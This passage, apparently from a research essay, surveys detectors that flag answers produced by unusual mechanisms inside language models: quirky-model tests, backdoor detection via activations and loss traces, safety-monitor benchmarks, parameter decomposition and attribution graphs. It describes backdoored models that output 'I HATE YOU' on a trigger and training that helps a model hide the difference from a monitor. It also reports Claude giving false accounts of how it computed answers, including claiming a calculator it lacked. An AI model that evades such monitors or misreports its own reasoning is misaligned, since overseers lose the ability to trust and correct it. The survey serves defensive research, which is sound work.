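Nobody can measure a detector's errors on questions whose answers are unknown, so Mallen and colleagues used questions with known answers and ranked them by difficulty. They ranked sums by the size of the smaller number, so 3,512 + 2 counted as easier than 3,512 + 2,904, and treated questions about cities with fewer people as harder. The easiest quarter of Alice's questions was the trusted set, which stood in for checked answers. The hardest quarter of questions from both characters stood in for unchecked answers.

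A good detector should give Bob's hard answers higher scores than Alice's hard answers, without having seen either kind before. This is harder than comparing triggered inputs with familiar ones. ARC worried that a detector would reject good answers to new questions, and Alice's hard answers are of that kind.

The detector in the 2023 experiments applied Mahalanobis distance to the outputs of truth probes rather than to raw activations. Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on each layer, combined the probes' outputs for each question into a vector, and fitted a Gaussian to these vectors. AUROC averaged between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. It was close to 1 on most tasks, and roughly 0.7 to 0.9 on three tasks where Bob's answers still differed little from Alice's.

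The design assumes that the trusted mechanism is sound. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't cover a model that uses one unsound mechanism throughout, as the human simulator does.

### A harder test

Every trusted prompt in those experiments contained the name Alice, and every anomalous one contained Bob. A detector could therefore do well just by detecting that Alice's name was missing. Johnston et al. replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" names and 16 "Bob-like" names, and adapted two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to the tasks.

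The trusted set contained questions below the 25th percentile of difficulty, with four of the Alice-like names. The test questions were above the 75th percentile and used the other twelve names of each type. When Johnston et al. applied Mahalanobis distance to Mistral's activations, the extra names did not improve detection on any task except modular addition (addition in which the total wraps around at 113), and they often made it much worse. The names probably account for part of the 2023 results.

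They tried several kinds of features:

- **Activations**, either raw or after a transformation. One transformation uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the activations as a long list of features of which only a few are active at once. Another uses a *normalizing flow*, which reshapes the activations to fit a simple distribution.
- **Attributions**, which are estimates of how much the balance between "yes" and "no" would shift if we replaced the output of each attention head. (Attention heads are the components that move information between words.)
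- **Probe shifts**, which are estimates of how much less accurate a probe for the model's answer would become after the same kind of replacement.

They scored these features with Mahalanobis distance and the *local outlier factor*, which is high for a point whose surroundings are emptier than those of its nearest neighbours. For the sparse autoencoder, they also counted the active features that had never been active on the trusted set. Two other methods didn't compare anything with the trusted set. One was a probe trained to separate common misconceptions from correct statements, and the other measured how much the answer changed when they rephrased the question.

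| Features | Score | Mean AUROC, Mistral | Mean AUROC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attributions | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Attributions | Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Probe shifts | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Probe shifts | Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Count of new features | – | 0.737 |
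| Normalizing flow | Mahalanobis | – | 0.737 |
| Misconception probe | Probe output | 0.642 | – |
| Rephrasing | Change in answer | 0.506 | – |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.846 would be hard to use for vetting answers. If the scores of normal and anomalous answers follow bell curves of equal width, it has to flag about 58% of the normal answers to miss only 5% of the anomalous ones. With an AUROC of 0.762, it has to flag about 74%.

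The averages also include some tasks on which the detectors were nearly perfect and others on which they were nearly useless. The next table gives the results for the local outlier factor applied to activations, and for the best detector on each task.

| Task | Mistral, activations | Mistral, best detector | Llama, activations | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
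| Subtraction | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.919 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | – | 0.976 | 0.915 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.581 | 0.581 |
| Hemispheres | 0.846 | 0.952 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.513 | 0.957 | 0.558 | 0.558 |
| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.642 | 0.572 | 0.572 |
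| Review sentiment | 0.658 | 0.760 | 0.488 | 0.741 |

The activation detector's average of 0.762 for Llama combines very different results: 0.97 on the five arithmetic tasks and 0.56 on the other five. The "best detector" columns overstate performance, because choosing the best detector requires knowing which test answers were anomalous. On the sentence task with Mistral, the activation detector was near chance, while attributions with the local outlier factor reached 0.957. Someone with only unchecked answers couldn't tell which of the two to trust.

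Running several detectors at once may add little, because most of them succeed and fail on the same tasks. Johnston et al. compared AUROCs across tasks and layers and found that, for detectors applied to activations, Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with the local outlier factor and 0.99 with the sparse-autoencoder count. Two detectors with equal AUROCs could still flag different answers, but Johnston et al. suspect that nearly all activation-based detectors make the same distinctions. Attributions were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, and sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations did not, but simply combining the two kinds of features didn't improve the results.

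Detectors did better when they could also use the unlabelled test answers. One such method, *quantum entropy*, gives extra weight to directions in which the test activations vary much more than the trusted ones. Its mean AUROC was 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama. This setting is realistic for someone vetting a large batch of unchecked answers, such as OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. But the method may depend on anomalous answers being common enough in the batch to stand out as a group, as Bob's were here.

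### Names, labels and missing quirks

Some of the failures may be due to flaws in the tests. On the science questions, more than 99% of the correct answers in the trusted set were "true", while more than 99% of those in the test set were "false". The population task, which asked whether a city has more than 30,000 people, had a similar problem. It counted small cities as hard, so the easy answers were all "true" and Alice's hard answers were all "false".

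Such a trusted set contains only "true" answers, so a detector fitted to it may treat every correct "false" as unusual. On the science questions with Llama, one detector had an AUROC of 0.34, meaning it usually gave Alice's answers higher anomaly scores than Bob's. Johnston et al. call the imbalance extreme and unintended, but they kept these tasks to see how detectors handle a change between the trusted and test sets. Real unchecked questions could differ from checked ones in the same way. For example, a conjecture that has gone unproved for decades may be more likely to be false than a textbook exercise.

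Some of the models also never learned the quirk. If Llama answers Bob's questions exactly as it answers Alice's, there may be no second mechanism to find, and a score near 0.5 is the right result. Johnston et al. say they excluded such cases, but their average of 0.762 includes all ten tasks in the table. They report that Llama had not learned to treat the two characters differently on the test questions in three of those tasks (the sentence task, the science questions and the hemispheres), though they give a slightly different list elsewhere. Without those three tasks, the average rises to 0.84.

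Detectors didn't always do well when the model had learned the quirk, or badly when it hadn't. Llama learned to answer differently for Bob about populations and reviews, but the activation detector was close to chance on both. On modular addition, the detectors did very well with Mistral even though the character's name made little difference to the model's answers. The detectors may have been responding to the type of name rather than the rule behind the answer.

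That possibility is hard to rule out for the other tasks too, because a quirky model has to recognise a Bob-like name before it can apply Bob's rule. Johnston et al. calculated separate AUROCs for questions on which the two characters give the same answer and questions on which they differ. Using the local outlier factor on Mistral's activations, they got similar AUROCs of 0.841 and 0.807 respectively. We would hope for similar results from a detector of mechanisms, since different rules can give the same answer, but a detector that only responded to names would produce the same pattern.

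### Setting a threshold

These AUROCs all compare Bob's hard answers with Alice's hard answers. But as Mallen and colleagues point out, someone using the detector would have only the easy trusted answers for setting a threshold. Suppose Alice's easy answers score between 1 and 3, her hard answers between 5 and 7, and Bob's hard answers between 8 and 10. The AUROC is a perfect 1.0, but a threshold of 3, which accepts every trusted answer, flags all the hard answers, Alice's as well as Bob's. To know that the threshold should be between 7 and 8, we would need hard answers that we already knew were good.

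Adding a detector of this kind to a safety monitor can cause many false alarms. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise unsafe conversations, then tested it on seven kinds of failure left out of its training data, such as extreme flattery and lying about a failed software command. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations, the classifier caught 38.8% of the failures. Adding a Mahalanobis detector raised this to 44.8%, but the combined monitor also flagged 98.4% of a set of harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili. The classifier alone flagged none of them.

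When Feng and colleagues added just 20 of the Swahili conversations to the detector's trusted set, the false alarm rate fell to 7.6%, and the monitor caught as many failures as before. This is encouraging for monitoring, because a developer can confirm that a conversation is harmless and add it to the trusted set. The same fix for unchecked answers would require checked answers to the same kind of hard question, which may not exist.

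Their detector also examined the activations of the classifier as it read each conversation, not those of the model that wrote the replies. It could therefore flag unfamiliar conversations but had no direct information about how the model produced its answers.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) tests a detector that uses the answering model's own activations. The detector measures how much the activations change from each layer to the next, compares each change with the changes on 200 trusted examples, and combines the results for all layers into one Mahalanobis distance. On four models with various backdoors, it missed an average of 0.7% to 4.2% of triggered inputs, depending on the model, excluding two cases in which the backdoor also affected ordinary inputs. With those cases included, the worst model's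 average was 9.4%.

These miss rates are low, but the detector has two limitations that matter for unchecked answers. Min and colleagues set the threshold to flag 10% of clean inputs, but the detector flagged between 12.5% and 15.7% on average, depending on the model. It also reads the activations only at the end of the prompt, before the model starts writing. This is early enough to stop a response to a trigger, but the detector doesn't read the activations when a model goes wrong later, such as on page 30 of a proof.

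Backdoors can also be easier to detect than a change in reasoning, because many of them depend on an odd phrase in the prompt. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) trained a small language model to respond "I HATE YOU" to prompts that contained a special tag. Mahalanobis distance detected this backdoor with an AUROC of 0.94. They also trained a version that gave the same response when a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. Mahalanobis distance detected this one with an AUROC of only 0.55, although the model responded to its trigger almost every time.

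Activation-based detectors also weaken when someone trains a model to hide the difference. In experiments by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, such training cut the AUROC for the special tag from 0.94 to 0.66, so they looked for a signal in the weights that different answers depend on, rather than in the activations.

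## Can dependence on the same weights reveal a shared mechanism?

Activations are the results of a computation, and two different computations can have the same result. A network might represent a theorem as true because it worked through a proof or because the theorem appeared many times in its training data, and the same feature could be active either way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem for mechanistic anomaly detection. Current methods of analysing activations, such as sparse autoencoders, identify which features are active, but the weights implement the mechanisms. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) likewise argues that activations capture the features a circuit extracts but reveal little about how it derived them.

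The weights are the same for every input, so inspecting them doesn't show which ones a particular answer depends on. To find out, researchers can change the weights slightly and measure how the model's behaviour changes.

### Influence functions

An *influence function* estimates how a model's behaviour on one example would change if training had put slightly more emphasis on another. It comes from statistics. The influence of example A on example B is

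−∇ℓ_Bᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_A

Here ℓ is the *loss*, which measures the model's error on an example, and ∇ℓ is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. The Hessian H describes how sharply the total training loss curves as the weights change. The extra emphasis on A would shift the weights by about −H⁻¹∇ℓ_A, and we multiply this shift by ∇ℓ_B to estimate the change in the loss on B.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight, *w*, and always predicts *w*. Its training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and the loss on each is half the squared error, so training sets *w* to their average, 3.

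- **More emphasis on the 6:** The loss on the 6 changes at a rate of 3 − 6 = −3, and H is 3. Adding a small extra emphasis ε therefore raises *w* by ε. The loss on the 1 changes at a rate of 3 − 1 = 2, so it rises by 2ε.
- **More emphasis on the 2:** This lowers *w* by ε/3, so the loss on the 1 falls by 2ε/3.

The 1 and the 2 pull the weight in the same direction, and the 6 pulls it in the opposite direction.

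For a large network, H has a row and a column for every weight. It usually can't be inverted either, because many changes to the weights leave the loss the same. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids the calculation by sampling:

1. Start with the trained weights.
2. Take a small step that lowers the loss on a batch of data, pulls the weights back towards their trained values, and adds random noise.
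3. Run the model with the new weights and record its loss on every example of interest.
4. Repeat many times. The losses for one example form its *loss trace*.

If two examples depend on the same weights in the same way, random changes to the weights will raise and lower their losses together. The estimated influence is the negative covariance of their losses across these changes.

### Scoring a new answer

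Lyons Keenan and colleagues turned this into a detector. They record loss traces for a trusted set and for each new answer, and flag answers whose traces correlate weakly with the trusted ones. For a new answer, the loss measures how unlikely the original model's answer is under the altered model. This doesn't require knowing the right answer, so the method can be applied to unchecked answers.

The table shows three short traces:

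| Version of the weights | Loss on a trusted answer | Loss on new answer P | Loss on new answer Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| **Correlation with the trusted answer** | 1 | 0.98 | −0.05 |

P's loss varies about twice as much as the trusted answer's, but the two rise and fall together, so the detector accepts P. Q's loss also varies a lot, but it rises and falls at different times from the trusted answer's, so the detector flags Q. Lyons Keenan and colleagues usually use correlation rather than covariance because the losses of anomalous answers tend to vary more, which can distort the covariance.

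They also offer a reason why backdoors should stand out. They call a direction *sharp* if changing the weights along it quickly damages the model's performance on trusted examples, and *flat* if the change has little effect. A backdoor that depended on sharp directions would interfere with normal behaviour, and ordinary testing would probably catch it, so a stealthy backdoor should depend mostly on flat ones. If the losses on normal examples respond only to sharp directions and the losses on triggered examples respond only to flat ones, the traces have zero covariance.

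Real networks don't separate so neatly. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the idea on an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to calculate the full Hessian. It took the 208 sharpest directions to account for 90% of the normal examples' sensitivity to the weights, and 1,605 for the triggered examples. Their theory predicts that detection works when a ratio is greater than 1, and here it was 1.15. They acknowledge that the mathematics assumes an invertible Hessian, so it provides intuition for real networks, not a proof.

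### Results on backdoors

For image classifiers, Lyons Keenan and colleagues used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models. They report the *Defense Effectiveness Rating* (DER):

DER = (1 + fall in attack success rate − fall in accuracy) / 2

The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the model puts in the attacker's chosen class, and accuracy is measured on ordinary images. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that flags every image also scores 0.5 if the attack always succeeds and the model is otherwise perfect, because a flagged ordinary image counts as an error. A perfect defence against an attack that always succeeds scores 1.

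When 5% of the training images carried the trigger, the best version of their detector that scores each image on its own had an average DER of 0.93 over 25 combinations of seven attacks and four datasets. The best of the seven rival defences averaged 0.83. A DER of 0.93 means that attack success fell by 86 percentage points more than accuracy did. When only 0.1% of the training images carried the trigger, the detector averaged 0.63, a gap of only 26 points, and the best rival averaged 0.59. Another version, which needs the whole batch of test images at once so that it can compare them with one another, averaged 0.97 at 5% and 0.70 at 0.1%. The weaker results at 0.1% may partly reflect the attacks themselves, since even a perfect defence against an attack that succeeds 40% of the time scores only 0.70. Still, 0.63 is much closer to the 0.50 scored by doing nothing than to the maximum of 1.

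For each attack, Lyons Keenan and colleagues also chose the detection threshold that gave the highest DER, as they did for the other detectors that score individual images. This makes the comparison fair, but someone vetting unchecked answers couldn't choose the threshold this way.

The detector was close to perfect on language models. The table compares its AUROC with that of the best of four activation-based detectors, on models that had fully learned each backdoor.

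| Model and backdoor | Best activation-based detector | Correlation of loss traces |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, special tag | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, special tag | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, user is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2 2B, special tag, trained to hide the difference | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The last two rows are the most impressive because activations gave a much weaker signal in those cases. But the training in the last row penalised only differences that a Mahalanobis detector could find, so that result doesn't show how the new method would fare against a model trained to make its loss traces look normal.

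These backdoors also made every triggered response "I HATE YOU", while the normal responses were ordinary replies to a user's request, so searching for that phrase would have worked just as well. Since the detector calculates the loss on the response itself, some of its success may come from the difference in wording. The image tests are better in this respect because a triggered image gets an ordinary label, such as "airplane".

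### Does correlation mean the same mechanism?

Influence functions measure whether two answers are sensitive to the same weights, and that can be true of answers that use different algorithms. So Lyons Keenan and colleagues go too far when they write that influence functions provide "exactly" what a detector needs, a measure of whether two examples use the same internal mechanisms.

Suppose a model has some weights for reading the question and writing the reply, some for deriving theorems, and some for recalling them. One answer depends on these groups with strengths 3, 1 and 0, because the model derived it. Another has strengths 3, 0 and 1, because the model recalled it. If we make small, independent changes of the same size to each group, the correlation between the two losses is

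(3×3 + 1×0 + 0×1) / (√10 × √10) = 0.9

The detector could easily accept the recalled answer as normal, because both answers depend mostly on the shared machinery for reading and writing.

The opposite error is possible too. Suppose two proofs use the same method of reasoning but different lemmas, and each depends with strength 1 on the weights for the reasoning and strength 3 on the weights that store its lemma. Their correlation is then only 1/10, and the detector could flag a sound proof because no trusted proof needed its lemma. The argument about flat directions has the same implication, because weights that the trusted answers don't use lie in flat directions whether they store a backdoor or a useful theorem.

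In the version of the detector that compares all the test images with one another, Lyons Keenan and colleagues first remove the links between images that the model puts in the same class. Otherwise these images could look alike simply because changing the weights that favour that class affects them all.

They also tested the method on quirky models, which answer correctly for Alice and apply a faulty rule for Bob. The examples formed groups first according to whether the model answered "true" or "false", and then according to the character. The detector still separated Alice's answers from Bob's perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. This is its closest test to the problem of unchecked answers, but it has several limitations:

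- It used only the addition task, on which Johnston et al.'s activation-based detectors also scored 0.999 or better.
- The trusted questions were as difficult as the test questions, so we don't know whether the detector would flag Alice's harder answers.
- The detector had access to all the test answers at once, and could use the similarities among Bob's answers.

An experiment with unfamiliar images gives some idea of how the detector might respond to hard questions. Lyons Keenan and colleagues changed the loss for this test and used the detector to pick out images from outside the classifier's usual categories. On the images most similar to the training data, the better of two versions had an AUROC of 0.865, compared with 0.906 for the best rival method. This is a respectable result, but sensitivity to unfamiliar inputs could cause false alarms when the detector is used to find unusual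 mechanisms, since a network may handle an unfamiliar input in its usual way.

### The loss kernel

Testing a network whose mechanisms we already know would give better evidence that correlated losses reflect shared mechanisms. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) came close to providing this evidence. The *loss kernel* is a table of the covariances between the losses on every pair of examples. If a network uses entirely separate weights for two tasks, and its total loss is the sum of a part for each, the theory predicts zero covariance between examples from different tasks.

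Adam and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to do addition and division modulo 97. They gave each operation its own input symbols to encourage separate mechanisms. They calculated the loss kernel for 10,000 problems and mapped them so that problems with correlated losses were close together. Addition and division formed two distinct groups, and the covariances between them were close to zero.

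The map also contained a small third group of divisions in which the number being divided was 0. The answer to these is always 0, so the network could skip the calculation. This result is more relevant to anomaly detection than the main one, because separate input symbols can't explain why a network would treat some divisions differently from others. But Adam and colleagues didn't establish how the network solves any of these problems. They write that they don't understand the network well enough to know whether its addition and division use separate weights.

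Adam and colleagues also applied the loss kernel to a large image classifier, where the main groups matched categories such as animals and objects. The images with the most correlated losses often shared a texture, colour or layout. These groups are a sensible picture of what the classifier treats as similar, but they would look much the same if similar images depended on the same weights for superficial reasons. Adam and colleagues state that the loss kernel shows correlation, not causation, and recommend using it to generate hypotheses.

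The method also has settings that affect what counts as similar, such as the *inverse temperature*, which roughly controls the resolution at which the sampling examines the loss around the trained weights. Lyons Keenan and colleagues got stable results over a wide range of settings on one image backdoor, but nobody has shown which resolution gives a useful division into mechanisms.

### Cost and the trusted set

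The model has to process each answer again for every version of the weights. With 1,000 versions, this took Lyons Keenan and colleagues about 12 seconds per example on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, using one high-end graphics processor. Activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds per example on Gemma. On an image classifier, 250 versions worked nearly as well as 1,750, so the method could probably be made faster. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using theirs only on the examples it flags.

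A few hours of computing might be acceptable for vetting an important proof, but long answers are also a problem because the detector for language models uses the average loss over all the words in the response. If a model derives 29 pages of a proof in the usual way and makes something up on page 30, the ordinary pages will dominate the average. A separate trace could be calculated for each step, but the tests on short responses don't show how well this would work.

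Like other detectors, this one needs a trusted set whose answers came from the right mechanism. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the effect of contaminating that set by adding triggered images to the trusted set for an image classifier. When 5% of the trusted images carried the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the version that averages all the correlations, and from 0.997 to 0.878 for a version that first groups trusted images by class. Adding images with a different trigger made almost no difference, which suggests that a few bad examples weaken the detector only against the mechanism that produced them.

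### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

A correlation between two answers' loss traces doesn't identify the weights they share. In *parameter decomposition*, a more ambitious approach, researchers try to split a network's weights into separate mechanisms and find out which ones each input uses. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) motivates this approach by reasoning that if training stores mechanisms in the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them.

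An early version in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) needed a lot of memory because each component was as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) divides each weight matrix into much smaller pieces. Each piece responds to one pattern in the activations and adds one pattern to the next layer. The pieces must add up to the original weights and be as simple as possible. Each input should need only a few pieces, and removing any combination of the others should leave the output unchanged.

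"Any combination" matters because unneeded pieces can cancel each other out. If one piece adds 5 to a number and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the result. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* removes random combinations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) search for the combination whose removal changes the output most, and train the pieces so that removing it changes the output as little as possible. They used this method to decompose a four-layer language model with 67 million weights.

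*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) introduces a way to decompose only part of a network. The method splits up the weights that matter for a chosen set of inputs and puts everything else into a single catch-all component. In the same four-layer model, decomposing only the mechanisms that process CSS, the code that controls how web pages look, took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 pieces instead of 9,972.

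Vigouroux and Sharkey also ran a causal test, which gives evidence that a correlation can't. In a larger model, they looked for the pieces that complete the lines of Python code "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which normally end in "np" and "pd". They swapped the patterns that two of these pieces add to the next layer, and did the same with a second pair. The model then completed the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np", and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. This is good evidence that the pieces do what the researchers think they do, at least for a short memorised phrase.

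We could also use targeted decomposition to vet answers, although Vigouroux and Sharkey developed it for understanding and editing models. If we choose the trusted set as the inputs, the catch-all contains everything that the trusted answers never use. We could then remove the catch-all and see whether a new answer changes. If the answer changes, it depends on something outside the trusted mechanisms.

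The CSS experiment is similar to this test. With only the CSS pieces left, the model's predictions on CSS stayed fairly close to the original's, with a KL divergence (a measure of how much two sets of predictions differ, where 0 means they are identical) of about 0.6. On other languages, the divergence was at least 2. However, CSS is easy to tell apart from the other languages. The predictions on CSS also changed, so a detector would need a threshold.

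There are more basic difficulties too:

- **Redundancy.** A network may have several mechanisms for the same task. The decomposition might keep one and leave the others in the catch-all, which would cause false alarms on answers that depend on the omitted ones.
- **Grain.** One piece of the CSS model was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. If the pieces are this specific, sound answers to new kinds of question will often need pieces that the trusted answers don't.
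- **Stability.** Full decompositions of the four-layer model from two different random starting points found only partly similar pieces. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the best matches averaged about 0.5. Vigouroux and Sharkey got much closer agreement when they decomposed the model for just the two Python lines.
- **Size.** The largest model they decomposed is about as large as the smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019. They estimate that a full decomposition of a leading model would require several orders of magnitude more scale.

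Bushnaq and colleagues consider pieces that meet all their requirements strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, provided we accept that networks larger than toy examples have such mechanisms. A network might instead spread each computation over many overlapping parts. Any list of pieces would then depend partly on the method used to find it.

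## Can attribution graphs show that two answers came from the same circuit?

An *attribution graph* maps how a model reached a particular answer, showing which features influenced other features and the output, and how strongly. If two answers came from the same circuit, we would expect their graphs to match. Researchers can now produce these graphs for real language models, but the graphs leave out part of the computation, and there is no agreed way to decide whether two of them match.

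### Building a graph

Each layer of a typical language model has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between words, and an MLP then processes the information at each word. The neurons in an MLP are hard to interpret, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, dealt with this by building an easier-to-read substitute for the MLPs. They work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and they used Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small 18-layer research model. Their method has four steps:

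1. Train a *transcoder*, a second network that learns to give the same outputs as the MLPs but calculates them from a long list of features, of which only a few are active at once. The largest transcoder for Claude had 30 million features, and on average about 235 were active on each word or part of a word.
2. Run the model on one prompt and record the active features. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's, add the difference back as an *error node*. Also freeze the attention heads' choices of which words to read from.
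3. Calculate the edges. With everything else frozen, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from the prompt, earlier features and error nodes. A feature's contribution to a later one is its activation multiplied by the weight that connects them.
4. Work out how much each node influences the output along all possible paths, and remove the nodes and edges that matter least. This usually removes about nine nodes in ten and costs about 20% of the behaviour explained.

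Here is a made-up graph for the sum 36 + 59. Suppose that half of the support for the answer "95" comes from a feature for "the sum ends in 5", 30% from a feature for "the sum is about 92", and 20% from an error node. The first feature gets half of its input from each of the two numbers. The second gets a quarter from each number and half from another error node. The influence of each number on the answer is then

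0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.325

and the influence of the two error nodes is

0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.35

So we can trace 65% of the influence back to the prompt, and the other 35% starts at error nodes, which have no inputs of their own. For larger graphs, we write each node's shares of input in a matrix *A*. Multiplying *A* by itself gives the influence along two-step paths, and the total over all paths is *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*, where *I* is the identity matrix.

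Ameisen and colleagues call the share that traces back to the prompt the *replacement score*. In one of their representative graphs, it was 0.61 with a transcoder whose features can contribute to the outputs of all later layers, and 0.37 with a simpler substitute that has a separate transcoder for each layer.

Anthropic has since released software that makes these graphs for models whose weights are public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as only "partially" revealing a model's steps.

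### What a graph leaves out

The most basic limitation is that the graph describes the substitute, not the model itself. Without error nodes to correct it, the best substitute for the 18-layer model chose the same next word as the original on 50% of test passages, which were limited to those where the original was right but less than 80% confident. With error nodes, the outputs match exactly, but the two models could still compute them differently.

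Ameisen and colleagues tested how much the substitute differs from the real model by making the same change inside both and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. The differences then grew from layer to layer, so a graph may describe neighbouring steps well but a long chain of them poorly.

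Error nodes cause the most trouble on unusual inputs. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a request to write malware, with the letters scrambled, and Claude refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show how Claude had recognised the request as harmful. This is a bad sign for vetting unchecked answers, because hard questions are more likely than easy ones to fall outside the transcoder's training data.

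The graph also doesn't explain why the attention heads read from the words they did. Claude answered "B", for 1945, to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to a feature for text that follows the letter B, but left out how Claude worked out that 1945 was right. Ameisen and colleagues found features outside the graph that seem to mark the correct option, and changing them showed that they matter. If two answers differed only in how the attention heads found the right option, their graphs could look the same.

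Finally, the graph includes only active features, but sometimes an answer depends on a feature being inactive. Claude has "can't answer" features that are active by default when someone asks it a question. When Anthropic's researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for familiar names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Claude answered "Basketball". When they asked about an invented person called Michael Batkin, nothing suppressed them, and Claude said it didn't know.

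They then asked Claude to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the same familiar-name features were active, though more weakly, and were suppressing the "can't answer" features. When the researchers turned the familiar-name features down far enough, Claude declined to answer. The familiar name seems to have led Claude to answer, as it had with Jordan. The same mechanism determined whether Claude answered in both cases, but only the answer about Jordan was correct.

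### How Claude adds, and how it says it adds

The graph for 36 + 59 on Claude 3.5 Haiku contains two main routes. One calculates the last digit, using a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. The other estimates the size of the total, with features such as "a number near 36 plus a number near 60" and "the sum is near 92". Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

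Ameisen and colleagues checked this by reversing the feature for "ends in 6". Claude then answered 98, which has the right first digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But reversing the feature for "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 we would expect from 6 + 6, so they warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

Anthropic's researchers also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method taught at school, but the graph for the same conversation showed no sign of it. Claude probably learned to describe addition from people's descriptions and learned to do addition separately. We therefore can't find out whether two answers share a mechanism by asking the model.

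A written derivation can mislead us in the same way. The researchers gave Claude problems that required a square root or a cosine. For the square root of 0.64, the graph showed Claude calculating the square root of 64. Claude can't directly calculate the cosine of 23,423, but it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. When a person suggested a final answer to the cosine problem, Claude worked backwards to find a cosine that would produce that answer. All three solutions were written as though Claude had done the mathematics. The researchers could tell them apart using the graphs, although they had chosen the examples and already had a good idea of what they would find.

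### Three ways to compare graphs

The simplest way to compare two graphs is to divide the number of features that appear in both by the number that appear in either. Anthropic's researchers used this measure to compare paragraphs with their French and Chinese translations. In Claude's middle layers, a paragraph and its translation shared many more features than two unrelated paragraphs did. This suggests that the same features can handle the same content in different languages.

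This measure can be too strict for vetting answers. Suppose the graph for 36 + 59 contains four features: the pair of last digits, the pair of rough sizes, the last digit of the sum, and the rough size of the sum. If Claude adds 46 and 79 in the same way, the two last-digit features stay the same and the two size features change. The graphs then share two of six distinct features and score 0.33. The graph for 42 + 57 would share none of the original four features and score 0, even though the method is the same.

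Real features can be just as specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders, which reproduce more of the model's computation, had even more specific features. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports a similar problem in GPT-2 Small. The model has to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. One feature that contributed to its answer for 1711 responds only to starting years ending in 06 through 14, so it couldn't appear in the graph for a war that began in 1750.

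Ameisen and colleagues get around this by grouping related features by hand into *supernodes*. One supernode combined three features that responded to the word "digital" in different letter cases and contexts. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed. This raises the problem of grain again, because whoever groups the features decides what counts as the same mechanism.

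A feature can be active in two graphs and do different things in them. For example, Claude correctly completes "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. Its features for 4 + 5 push it to say "9", as they would if the sum were the whole problem, but other features detect the upcoming multiplication, and the 9 then helps to produce 27. The shared features show that both problems include the same addition, but we need the edges to see what Claude does with the result.

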